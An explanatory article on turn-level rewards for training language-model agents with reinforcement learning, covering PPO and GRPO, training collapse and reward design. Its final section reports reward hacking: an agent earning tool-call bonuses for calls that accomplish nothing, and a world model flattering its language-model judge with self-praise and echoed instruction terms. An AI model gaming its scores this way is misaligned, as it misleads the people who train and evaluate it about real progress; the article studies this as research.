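# Turn-level rewards in multi-turn dialogue and agentic reinforcement learning

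## What is a turn, and what does it mean to reward one?

A turn is one reply by a language model in a conversation, or one call it makes to a tool such as a search engine. A turn-level reward is a score that a training procedure gives to a single turn. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, describes the agent's goal as maximising its cumulative reward, which it calls the return. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* that researchers who train language models to use tools have mostly given a single reward for the whole task. An agent may act dozens of times before receiving that reward, and the training procedure then has to judge every action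 by the same number. With turn-level rewards, some of the scoring is done at individual turns instead.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning step is a longer piece of the model's working, such as one line of a calculation. Its boundaries are largely a matter of convention, since the model just keeps writing past them. A turn is one complete output, including any reasoning before the visible part, and it ends where something outside the model responds. An episode is the whole conversation or task attempt, and researchers call a recorded episode a rollout or a trajectory.

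That outside answer changes the mathematical model. Within a single response, the next situation is the text so far plus one more token, but after a turn it depends on what a customer types or what a database returns. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how training methods distribute credit, Zhang (2026) therefore models pure reasoning as a series of token choices and agent work as a series of turns, each turn being one action in a world that the agent sees only in part. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) place the reward on the token that closes the turn and give every other token zero, because an environment executes a command only when the command is complete. They also leave the environment's text out of the training loss, since the model did not write it.

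Defined this way, "turn" covers both a round of tool calling and an exchange with a person. The literature uses the term more loosely. *Divergent Paths* (2026) uses "step" for one assistant turn, with either the tool's result or the user's reply as the observation that follows. Wei and colleagues include the environment's feedback in the action, so their turn contains both the model's output and the response to it. The narrower sense, the model's output alone, suits a discussion of rewards better because the model controls only its output.

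Papers use "multi-turn" even more loosely. In the first experiment of Wei and colleagues, an episode has two turns, in which the agent searches Wikipedia and then answers a trivia question. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) trains an airline service agent with a cap of 40 turns. Zhang says agent episodes run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites a software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Papers also count turns differently. Modecrua and colleagues report that their untrained model took 56 turns on one cancellation task and the trained model took 28, but in the transcript they print, the trained model's successive tool calls are numbered 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, so the tools' answers apparently count as turns too. Wang and Ammanabrolu complain that some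 papers apply the label to a single question answered using tools, so results are not comparable across papers.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction. They ask whether the model's behaviour at one turn depends on earlier turns and can affect later ones, and they distinguish fixed transcripts from settings where the model's reply changes what comes next. In a fixed transcript, a badly chosen question has no effect on the next user message, which is already written. A turn can be good or bad because of its consequences only in an interactive setting, and most of the difficulty in rewarding turns comes from those consequences.

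### An airline booking in four turns

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests a language model as a customer-service agent. A second language model, called a user simulator, plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent cannot see. The airline version has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. At each turn, the agent writes either a message to the customer or a tool call.

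Suppose a customer wants to move to a later flight. Cut down to its tool calls, a successful episode runs as follows:

1. The agent calls `get_user_details` and receives the customer's profile.
2. It calls `get_reservation_details` and receives the booking.
3. It calls `search_direct_flight` with a route and a date, and receives a list of flights.
4. It calls `update_reservation_flights`, and the booking changes.

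A real conversation would also include messages asking for the customer's ID or confirming the new fare, and each message would be a turn. Yao and colleagues allow up to 30 agent actions per task.

A program scores the episode once, at the end. It compares the final database with the single correct one and checks that the agent's messages contained whatever information the customer needed. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. An agent that looks up the right customer and the right booking, then searches the wrong date and books a flight from that list, gets 0, the same as if it had never found the customer. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could also get a 1 despite breaching the shop's policy, for example by processing a product return without asking for explicit confirmation.

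In reinforcement learning terms, the state at turn three is all the information the agent has: its instructions, the conversation, the profile and the booking. It cannot see the rest of the database. The action is the whole search call, and the policy is the model, which assigns a probability to every possible action in every state.

The return from turn *k* is the sum of the rewards from that turn onwards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are:

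G_k = r_k + γ·r_(k+1) + γ²·r_(k+2) + …

With a single reward of 1 at turn four and γ = 0.9, the value that Modecrua and colleagues use, the returns from turns one to four are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the same reward came at the end of a 40-turn episode, the first turn's return would be 0.9³⁹, or about 0.016. Choosing γ therefore means assuming how quickly credit should shrink for earlier turns. That assumption is poor in this example, because looking up the wrong customer at turn one would ruin the task as surely as a mistake at turn four.

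A return also needs something to stand against. If the task is so easy that the agent nearly always succeeds, a return of 1 is no evidence that any particular action was a good idea. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the return to expect anyway. The difference is the advantage, which Zhang writes in the standard form

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the expected return from state *s* and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action *a* there. Say that agents who have just retrieved the booking go on to succeed half the time, so V = 0.5. If a search on the right date raises the chance of success to 0.7, that search has an advantage of +0.2. A search on the wrong date, leaving a chance of 0.1, has an advantage of −0.4. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its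 size.

### PPO and GRPO

The true V and Q for a language model are unknown, so the algorithms have to estimate the advantage, and they differ mainly in how they do it. Two of these algorithms dominate the literature on turn-level rewards.

The older one is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. It starts from a worry about size: a few lucky rollouts could push the model a long way in a bad direction. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, handles this with a ratio ρ, the probability of an action under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. For each action PPO maximises

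min( ρ·A , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where the clip function holds ρ within the stated range. For language models the calculation runs token by token. Take ε = 0.2 and suppose that the token for the correct date had a probability of 0.50 when the agent wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops improving once the probability reaches 0.60, so the update has no reason to push further. For a token with a negative advantage the incentive runs out at 0.40. The next batch of rollouts can then move the probability again from its new position.

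For the advantage itself PPO usually relies on a second model, the critic, which learns to predict the return from each state; *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard arrangement. The critic's predictions enter through a quantity called the temporal-difference error:

δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

The temporal-difference error measures how much better or worse the critic's predicted return is after an action than before it, counting any reward received for the action. If the critic predicts 0.5 before a flight search and 0.2 after the agent searches the wrong date, then with γ = 1 the error is −0.3, even though no reward has arrived yet. Generalised advantage estimation, the usual method, adds up the errors from the current step to the end of the episode, weighting the error *l* steps ahead by (γλ)^l. With λ = 0, only the current error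 counts, and with λ = 1, the sum equals the actual return minus the critic's prediction.

An accurate critic can thus distinguish good turns from bad ones even when the only reward comes at the end. But accuracy is hard to achieve, because the critic has to learn what a half-finished booking is worth from the same scarce final scores. It also takes a lot of memory and compute, since it is typically as large as the model being trained, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

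Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without it. The algorithm first appeared in DeepSeekMath, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts. It has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. For a group of G rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

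that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Modecrua and colleagues use groups of four. If one of four attempts at the flight change succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success receives +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If three succeed, the numbers reverse: +0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the lone failure. A rare result therefore moves the model more than a common one, and a group in which all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, produces no advantage at all. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a penalty that holds the model near a reference copy of itself.

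This saving loses detail, because the group mean estimates how well the agent does on this task from the start, not how promising the rollout looked just before turn three. In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so in the failed booking the correct customer lookup receives −0.58, just as the mistaken search does. Wei and colleagues blame this uniform treatment for unstable training on long tasks.

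### Three ways to place the reward

Now suppose the trainer can also score some of the earlier turns, perhaps by checking whether each tool call retrieved the right record. Wei and colleagues distinguish three reward structures based on what happens to those scores.

The simplest scheme, a terminal reward, ignores intermediate scores. The agent receives only the outcome reward, which is the score for the final result, and every earlier turn gets zero. This is a sparse reward. With a delayed reward, the trainer adds the intermediate scores to the outcome score and gives the agent the total at the end. With per-turn rewards, the trainer gives each intermediate score to the turn that earned it and the outcome score to the last turn. These rewards are dense because most turns receive one.

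In the failed booking example, the trainer might give 0.2 for each correct lookup, 0 for a search on the wrong date, and 1 for a correct final booking. With these illustrative numbers and no discounting, the three structures compare as follows.

| Reward structure | Turn 1: right customer | Turn 2: right booking | Turn 3: wrong date | Turn 4: wrong flight | Return from turn 1 | Return from turn 3 |
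|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Per turn | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Merged and per-turn rewards give the same total for the episode. Wei and colleagues call them return-equivalent, and an agent that maximised its total perfectly would behave the same under either. But what the agent can learn from a limited number of attempts differs. Merging does help to compare rollouts, because this failure, with 0.4, now ranks above one in which the agent never found the customer. Within the rollout, though, merging is misleading, because the wrong search appears to be followed by a reward of 0.4, which was for the two lookups. With per-turn rewards, the return from turn three is correctly 0.

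How much of this turn-level detail training can use depends on the algorithm. Basic GRPO takes one number per rollout, so it can use the terminal reward or the merged sum, but not a separate score for a single turn. PPO accepts a reward on any token, so the trainer need only put each score on the last token of its turn. Wei and colleagues develop per-turn versions of both, MT-GRPO and MT-PPO.

### Dialogue systems before large language models

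Turn-level rewards predate today's large language models. In the 2010s, engineers used reinforcement learning to train spoken dialogue systems that found restaurants or bus times for people over the telephone. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) describes the typical reward as a small penalty for every turn and a large bonus for success at the end. The paper's own system lost 1 point per turn and gained 20 for a successful dialogue, so a success in eight turns scored 12. A success that took the maximum of 30 turns would have scored −10, which is worse than the −5 for failing after five turns. This probably mattered little, because successful dialogues in the data averaged fewer than ten turns.

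Deciding what counted as success was harder. In one of their examples, a paid test user had instructions to get a restaurant's phone number and address, got only the number, and rated the call a success, but the automatic check recorded a failure. Real callers have no instruction sheet to check the call against. Su, Gašić and colleagues trained a model to predict success and asked the caller only when the prediction was uncertain.

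The system received the same 1-point penalty at every turn, whether its question was useful or pointless, so the penalty carried almost no information about individual turns. In *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) argued that such systems explored so many bad paths because informative rewards were sparse. They trained a neural network on simulated dialogues to predict a dialogue's return as the sum of one number per turn. They then gave the system an extra reward at each turn, based on the change in the network's output from one turn to the next. They chose this form because Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had proved in 1999 that, in a fully observable task, such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. With human callers, the system learned faster early in training over 400 dialogues, though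 the comparison averaged only three training runs for each version.

Chatbots had no booking to complete, so there was no obvious success to reward. The neural chatbots of the time learned to predict the next line of film dialogue. They tended to reply "I don't know", and two copies talking to each other could repeat "See you later" indefinitely. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) attributed these failures to training that treated utterances one at a time and ignored their influence on what followed. They had two copies of a model talk to each other for up to five turns and scored every utterance by formula. A quarter of the score depended on how unlikely the utterance was to draw any of eight listed dull replies, a quarter on how much it differed from the same speaker's previous line, and half on how well it fitted the conversation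 so far. The resulting chatbot asked more questions and kept simulated conversations going for longer, although both sample dialogues in the paper still reach "I don't know what you are talking about" within seven turns.

Li, Monroe and colleagues scored each utterance separately, so their scores were turn-level rewards in the full sense. As written, however, their update rule adjusts every utterance according to the sum of rewards over the entire dialogue, including those earned before the utterance appeared. All turns therefore receive the same credit, which is the merged structure in Wei and colleagues' scheme.

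## Why does training on one reward per episode become unstable over many turns?

Agents that train on a single end-of-episode reward can improve for a while and then collapse. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple games and saw this happen on several of them. This is partly because every turn gets the same credit, whatever it contributed, and the score becomes a noisier measure of any one turn's contribution as episodes lengthen. On a hard task, all of GRPO's rollouts may also fail, which leaves no differences in reward to learn from. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the others, and some of the collapses reported in the literature have causes unrelated to the reward.

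### Equal credit and noise

Suppose an agent gets each turn right 80% of the time, turns are independent, and one wrong turn makes the episode fail. A ten-turn episode then succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In the failed episodes, an average of nearly eight of the ten turns were right, but basic GRPO gives those correct turns the same negative advantage as the mistakes. When the agent gets turn three right, the episode still fails 87% of the time.

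Training still moves in the right direction on average. Wrong turns never appear in successful episodes, so over enough rollouts a right turn earns a better average score than a wrong one. But longer episodes require many more rollouts. In this model, the correlation between getting one particular turn right and succeeding overall is 0.17 for ten turns and 0.05 for twenty. The number of samples needed to detect a correlation is roughly proportional to the inverse of its square, so going from ten turns to twenty requires about ten times as many rollouts.

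Rewards that are not all-or-nothing also get noisier with more turns. If each turn adds independent randomness to the final score, the score's variance grows in proportion to the number of turns, while the effect of any one turn stays the same size. Some of this randomness comes from the environment, so better credit for individual turns would not remove it. In Frozen Lake, one of RAGEN's games, the agent crosses a slippery grid and moves in the direction it chose only a third of the time, so two rollouts with identical actions can end differently. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou et al., 2025) argues that this kind of randomness makes GRPO's group comparisons less reliable in multi-turn tasks than in single-turn ones.

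### When every rollout fails

If each turn succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *G* rollouts in a group score 0 over *T* turns is (1 − p^T)^G. GRPO then assigns every rollout in the group an advantage of zero. The table shows this probability for groups of eight.

| Turns | Episode succeeds (80% per turn) | All eight fail (80% per turn) | Episode succeeds (95% per turn) | All eight fail (95% per turn) |
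|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 4% | 77% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 11% | 40% | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 91% | 36% | 3% |
| 40 | 0.01% | 99.9% | 13% | 33% |

Larger groups are more likely to include a success, but they take a lot of compute. With an 80% chance of success on each of 20 turns, a group needs about 60 rollouts for an even chance of at least one fully successful episode.

The calculation assumes that turns are independent, that no mistake is recoverable, and that all tasks are equally hard. Real agents can repeat a bad search, which makes the table too pessimistic, but one mistake can also lead to another. When tasks differ in difficulty, more groups fail entirely for the same overall success rate, because the successes are concentrated in the easy tasks. On those easy tasks, entire groups can succeed. At 99% success per turn, all eight rollouts of a ten-turn task succeed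 45% of the time, and every advantage is again zero.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGEN-2* that groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward can harm training. Training objectives usually contain terms besides the reward, such as a penalty that keeps the model near its reference copy and a bonus for varied output, and these terms still act when the advantages are zero. The researchers sorted tasks into six equal sets by how much the reward varied between rollouts. The part of the gradient that came from the reward grew with this variance, while the part that came from the other terms was about the same size in every set. They also proved that the reward part can be no larger than a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards, so when every rollout in a group fails, only the terms unrelated to the task contribute to the gradient.

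To test whether variance was the cause, the researchers trained four models, each on one quarter of the tasks as ranked by reward variance. Performance fell steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. They therefore rank the tasks in each batch by reward variance and keep the top ones until they reach a chosen share of the total variance. With PPO and Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, this raised peak success on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%. It made no difference on an arithmetic game that the model already solved 97.9% of the time. On Frozen Lake, the benefit disappeared when the researchers made at least 80% of the movement random, presumably because the variance then reflected luck more than skill.

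Another approach is to fine-tune the model on correct transcripts before reinforcement learning, to raise its success rate. But in *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue that once a model has learned one good way to do a task, it tends to produce near-identical rollouts, which all succeed or all fail. They therefore fine-tuned on a mixture of successes and failures and put a high-reward or low-reward label in each prompt. During GRPO they gave different labels to rollouts in the same group, so that the model tried to succeed in some and imitated failure in others. The reward remained a single 0 or 1 per episode.

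On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 48.75% after ordinary warm-up followed by GRPO. Warm-up on the labelled mixture, followed by the same GRPO, raised the score to 73.75%, and also mixing the labels within groups raised it to 85.00%. Most of the gain therefore came from the fine-tuning data. Mixing labels after an ordinary warm-up did not help (46.25%), probably because the model had never learned what the labels meant. With Llama-3.1-8B, the full method beat mixed warm-up alone by 2.5 points, which is two tasks if the test set has 80, as the percentages suggest.

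### Reasoning that turns into a formula

The collapse that Wang and colleagues describe in RAGEN develops gradually. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three games, and a 3-billion-parameter version on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a request. In Bandit, a single-turn game, the agent chooses between two slot-machine arms. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15, and Dragon gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time. Episodes in the other two games, Sokoban and Frozen Lake, lasted at most five turns. Each batch contained eight tasks, with 16 rollouts per task.

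PPO and GRPO both improved and then collapsed on Bandit and Sokoban, but PPO collapsed later. GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake. Neither collapsed on WebShop, where the model started with a high score.

The researchers call this failure an "echo trap". The model learns from its own output, and wording that happened to earn a reward becomes more common until the model writes little else. Before training, the Bandit model gave varied guesses about what each arm's name implied. By step 150, it gave nearly identical answers saying it would pick Dragon. Dragon is the better arm, with an average payout of 0.25, so in these examples the model stopped giving reasons but still chose correctly.

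Some measurements changed before the average reward fell. The most useful was the standard deviation of the reward among rollouts of the same task. With PPO on Frozen Lake, it dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On Bandit, it reached its lowest point around step 70, while the average reward was still rising towards its peak at step 120. On Sokoban, both fell near step 10, so there was no warning. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, declined smoothly in a healthy run and often changed erratically in failing ones. A spike in the gradient norm, the size of the computed update, came late, and runs were unlikely to recover after it. It appeared at step 170 on Bandit, 110 on Sokoban and 90 on Frozen Lake.

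StarPO-S, a stabilised version of StarPO, keeps only the tasks whose rewards vary most, by default a quarter of them. It also uses a critic, drops the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and lets a token's probability rise by 28% instead of 20% before PPO clips the update. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping three-quarters of the rollouts delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it. GRPO benefited only modestly.

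Greater stability did not make the agents good at the games, however. StarPO-S solved 20.3% of Sokoban puzzles, while supervised training on solutions from a search program reached 74.6%. On Frozen Lake, StarPO-S scored 21.8% and supervised training scored 23%.

The later RAGEN-2 experiments cast doubt on entropy as a warning sign. Wang and colleagues found that a model's reasoning about each puzzle can stay varied while ceasing to depend on which puzzle it is, a failure they call template collapse. Entropy misses this because it measures variety within one task. They instead calculate how probable the model finds a passage of reasoning under each task in the batch, and check whether the probability is highest for the task that produced it. With 64 tasks, guessing would be right 1.56% of the time. In their runs, this accuracy fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Across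 runs, the best measure of this kind had a correlation of +0.39 with final success, against −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. A correlation of 0.39 is still too weak to predict the outcome of a single run with much confidence.

In RAGEN's Sokoban runs, the average length of the reasoning fell from 307 tokens to about 90 over 200 steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that the outcome reward contributes to this loss because it is sparse and delayed, and so doesn't distinguish a sound plan from successful trial and error. In one episode they print, the agent describes pushing the target, which is impossible, and later pushing a box on its left that is actually directly above it. The box still reaches the target, and the final turn earns a positive reward. A separate score for each move would not have penalized the bad reasoning either, unless the scorer also read the reasoning.

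### Crashes that begin in the text

Other training runs fail abruptly. Li and colleagues investigated a series of crashes while training Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop with GRPO and the model's long reasoning mode turned on. They first suspected that dividing by the group's standard deviation was causing large swings in the advantage, but the model still crashed after they removed that step. Removing the penalty for diverging from the reference model had little effect. Training on more questions with fewer rollouts of each delayed the crash but did not prevent it.

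They concluded that the remaining causes were equal credit for all turns and noisy group estimates. They inferred this by elimination and did not vary either factor on its own. Switching to PPO, which has a critic, stopped the crashes, but it changes both factors at once. With its reasoning mode off, the same model trained under GRPO without crashing and reached an average reward of 0.78, although all turns still received equal credit. With reasoning on, even the PPO versions reached only 0.54 and 0.55. Equal credit alone was therefore not enough to cause the WebShop crash, and long reasoning seems to have been necessary too. GRPO also crashed on Sokoban with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, so Qwen3's reasoning mode cannot be the whole explanation.

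In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trace instability in multi-turn training to the tool's output. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems by writing Python code, running it and reading the output. Training was smooth with only one response per problem, but the gradient spiked repeatedly with multiple turns. Text from a code interpreter can look quite unlike the text the model learned from, and after reading it the model becomes less predictable and writes tokens to which it had given very low probability. Those tokens become part of the input for the next turn, where the drift gets worse. In one rollout, the first turn was normal, improbable passages appeared in the second and third, and the fourth was nonsense.

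Improbable tokens are dangerous because of how the update works. Xue and colleagues derive the size of the gradient for a single token *c*, measured at the model's output layer. It is proportional to

ρ · |A| · √(1 − 2P(c) + Σ_j P(j)²)

where P(c) is the token's probability, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and ρ is PPO's ratio of new to old probability. If the model was nearly certain of the token it wrote, the square root is close to 0. If it was nearly certain of some other token, the square root approaches √2. Surprising tokens therefore pull much harder on the model than expected ones.

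The ratio ρ can make this far worse. Suppose a token had probability 0.0001 when the model wrote it, and an update aimed at other tokens raises that to 0.001. Then ρ is 10. With an advantage of −0.58, PPO takes the smaller of −5.8 (unclipped) and −0.70 (clipped at 1.2), so it uses −5.8. Clipping doesn't help here because it caps the ratio only when the advantage is positive.

Xue and colleagues noticed that failing rollouts often contained what they call a void turn, one with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Typical examples are half-written programs, repetitive text and responses that stop too early. They exclude any rollout with a void turn from the update. The best score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination was then 50.5, up from 20.8 with unfiltered multi-turn training. Filtering individual tokens helped much less. Removing the least probable tokens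 gave 23.3, and removing those with the highest ratios gave 26.3.

They argue that their method also corrects unfair credit, because a collapse in turn four no longer counts against good work in turn one. They cite a version that stopped generation at a void turn but still trained on the rollout, and scored only 26.1. But that version also kept the void turn's own improbable tokens in the update, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fairer credit. The filter may not work elsewhere either. They caution that void turns may not be a suitable warning sign outside this kind of tool use, and in a customer-service conversation a turn with no tool call may be exactly what the customer needs.

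Sometimes a few formatting tokens make training unstable. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 300 tasks from the Berkeley benchmark. An episode scored 1 only if both the final state and the sequence of calls passed the check. Under GRPO alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average score fell from 3.5% to 0, and Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 12.5% to 1.5%.

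Models use control tokens to mark the beginning and end of a tool call and the end of a turn. In the Qwen2.5 run, these tokens began to appear in the wrong places, such as the middle of an ordinary reply. Later, much of the output consisted of the token that opens a tool call followed immediately by the token that ends the turn, with no call in between. The researchers conclude that training had raised the probability of particular control tokens and left the underlying ability intact.

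The evidence that the ability remained intact comes from a second benchmark, ACEBench. In the format used for training, the GRPO model scored 0, while the untrained model scored 31.6. In ACEBench's own format, the GRPO model scored 24.75 and the untrained model 26.00, so the trained model could still make tool calls when prompted in a different format. This evidence covers only simple calls, though. Every model, trained or not, scored 0 on multi-turn tasks in ACEBench's format, so it is unknown whether any multi-turn skill survived.

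The most reliable remedy was to alternate reinforcement learning with supervised training. One version trained the model on correct solutions to the tasks where every rollout had failed, which brought Qwen2.5 to 20.0% and Qwen3 to 23.25%. A second version added a larger model's written critiques of the attempts and brought them to 25.75% and 19.5%, respectively. Supervised training only at the start was less reliable. It helped Qwen2.5 reach 17.25%, but Qwen3 still finished at 0%. Hao and colleagues attribute Qwen3's failure to the reinforcement learning prompts, which contained an empty reasoning section that the supervised examples lacked.

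### How much of this is due to sparse reward?

Sparse reward explains a lack of progress better than it explains a crash. When every rollout in a group fails, the reward provides no learning signal. Qwen2.5 began Hao and colleagues' experiment with a success rate of 3.5%, and if that rate had applied equally to every task, about three-quarters of groups of eight would have failed completely. That should slow learning, but it does not explain why control tokens in particular became more common. The experiment used the same all-or-nothing reward throughout, so it cannot show whether partial credit would have prevented the problem. It also does not show why the supervised solutions helped, because they both repaired the format and provided a learning signal on tasks where GRPO had none.

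RAGEN offers the clearest evidence that training can collapse without sparse rewards. The model collapsed on Bandit, which has only one turn and therefore no delayed reward. It also collapsed on Sokoban, which subtracts 0.1 for every action and adds 1 for a box on its target and 10 for finishing. Frozen Lake has the sparsest reward of the three games, 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but GRPO was more stable than PPO there. Wang and colleagues think PPO's critic struggled to predict the value of a position on slippery ice.

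The Sokoban result does not rule out equal credit across turns as a cause of the instability, however. The environment gave the agent dense rewards, but GRPO summed them over each episode, so the update used a single number. That number could be used to rank failed attempts against one another, but not to identify which turn went wrong.

Some fixes have worked without changing the outcome reward. Dropping rollouts with void turns more than doubled a mathematics score, and mixing good and bad examples in the warm-up raised tool-use accuracy by 25 points. Anyone whose training runs are crashing therefore has good reason to check the tool output, the prompt format and the variety within each group before designing a reward for every turn.

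## Where can a reward for a single turn come from, and how is each kind gamed?

To reward one turn of a flight booking, a trainer needs a way to score it other than the final result. A program can check the tool call, or a second model can read the turn and grade it. If the trainer already has the correct answer, they can also measure how much the turn raised the probability of that answer. The user's approval can serve as a reward too, though it can teach the agent to flatter. All of these scores tend to rise with progress on the task, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the task gets completed. An agent can therefore learn to raise its score without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

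### Rule checks on tool calls

Rule checks take the least compute of any source of turn rewards. In the airline example, a program could check whether the flight search has the right format, whether it ran without an error, and whether it matches the search in a reference solution. A well-formed search for the wrong date would pass the first two checks. The third would catch the mistake, but it requires someone to write the reference, and it also penalises an agent that finds the right flight in a different way.

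Song, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReasoner*, used several such checks to train models that solve visual puzzles with tools for reading text, marking points and drawing paths. Each tool call scores from 0 to 4, depending on its structure, the tool's name, the parameter names and the parameter contents. The reward for the whole rollout is

R = R_format · (λ_tool·R_tool + λ_acc·R_acc)

where R_tool is the average score of the calls, R_acc is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the λs are weights. R_format is 1 only if every turn has the right format, so a single malformed turn wipes out the reward.

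Because R_tool is an average, an agent cannot increase it by adding more calls of the same quality. Song and colleagues also give the full reward for a correct answer whether or not the agent used tools, so the quality of its calls matters only when the answer is wrong. This removes the incentive to make needless calls on problems the agent can solve. When it fails to solve a problem, though, it can still earn partial credit for calls that score well but don't help.

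*StepSearch* (2025) scores a search agent's queries by their word-level F1 against reference keywords. The score is high only if a query contains most of the reference words and few others, so an agent can't get a high score by stuffing a query with every plausible keyword. *StepSearch* also rewards each round of searching for new information and penalizes it for redundancy.

Rule checks that look sensible can make training worse. Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They tried a reward for correct tool calls alone, and another that also checked whether the retrieved passages contained the answer. Training often collapsed with the second reward, even though it seems closer to the goal. With the reward for correct calls alone, PPO averaged 29.5% exact matches over seven tests, against 37.3% with no turn rewards. GRPO improved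 slightly, from 28.5% to 30.4%. It is unclear from these scores whether the agent was gaming the checks or the checks were just a poor guide.

*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that could operate desktop software either by clicking on screenshots or by calling text-based tools. The model called a tool on only 55 of 309 tasks, although 230 of the tasks had a suitable tool. To encourage tool use, the researchers added a bonus for tool calls, with conditions meant to keep the model from making calls just to collect it. A call earned the bonus only if it ran successfully and did more than read data, and calling the same tool with the same arguments earned it only once per rollout.

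They also had to choose where the bonus entered the calculation. Their version of GRPO standardises each rollout's return within its group and then divides by the number of steps, T. A bonus inside the return would have shrunk to about 0.0001, so they added it afterwards:

A_t = (1/T) · (R − mean) / std + 0.1·b_t

where b_t is 1 if the call at step *t* earns the bonus and 0 otherwise. The part that came from the outcome had a typical size of 0.07, so the bonus outweighed it wherever it applied.

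Within 23 training steps, the agent's rate of tool use on spreadsheet tasks rose from 3% to 33%, but none of the 48 held-out tasks went from failure to success and stayed there. At least 98% of the tool calls ran without an error. However, none of 23 find-and-replace calls with search patterns had the intended effect, and neither did any of 16 format conversions. The software reported success even when a pattern had matched nothing.

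The once-per-call rule stopped simple repetition, but the agent still earned the bonus for calls that accomplished nothing, and it could also have collected the bonus again by slightly changing an argument. Fan and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of skill, which they consider a problem of data rather than reward design. This has some support, because hints in the prompt also increased tool use without improving accuracy. Checking the effect of each call, such as whether any cell had changed, would at least have withheld the bonus from calls that did nothing, but it could not have taught the model to write a working pattern if the model never produced one.

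### Turn judges

A judge can assess qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as whether the agent explained a fare difference clearly. But the agent writes the text that the judge reads, and it can learn which wording gets high scores.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a clear case of a model gaming a language-model judge. The Qwen Team was training world models, which predict what a computer environment will return, such as the terminal output after a command. The judge graded each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The world model learned to insert praise for its own work into the predicted output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both tricks raised the grade without making the prediction more accurate.

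To make the judge harder to game, the team gave it only the model's prediction, not its reasoning. The judge had to use exact match to grade any part of the output that had a single correct value, so praise there earned nothing. On some of the data, a program also checked the prediction, and the team weighted the judge's grade and the program's result nine to one.

If that ratio applies to each prediction, the program is a fairly weak safeguard. Both scores go up to 25 points, so a model loses 2.5 points if its prediction fails the program's check, but it could gain 4.5 by flattering the judge into giving one extra mark on each of the five criteria.

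Comparing each prediction with the real output gave a poorer training signal, although it should leave less room for flattery. The team showed the judge the real output and asked whether the current model or its initial version had predicted it more closely. Training was slow, and the judge's preference was unstable when both predictions were plausible. The team also tried asking the judge whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, but this barely worked because the judge often rejected predictions that were almost identical to the real output.

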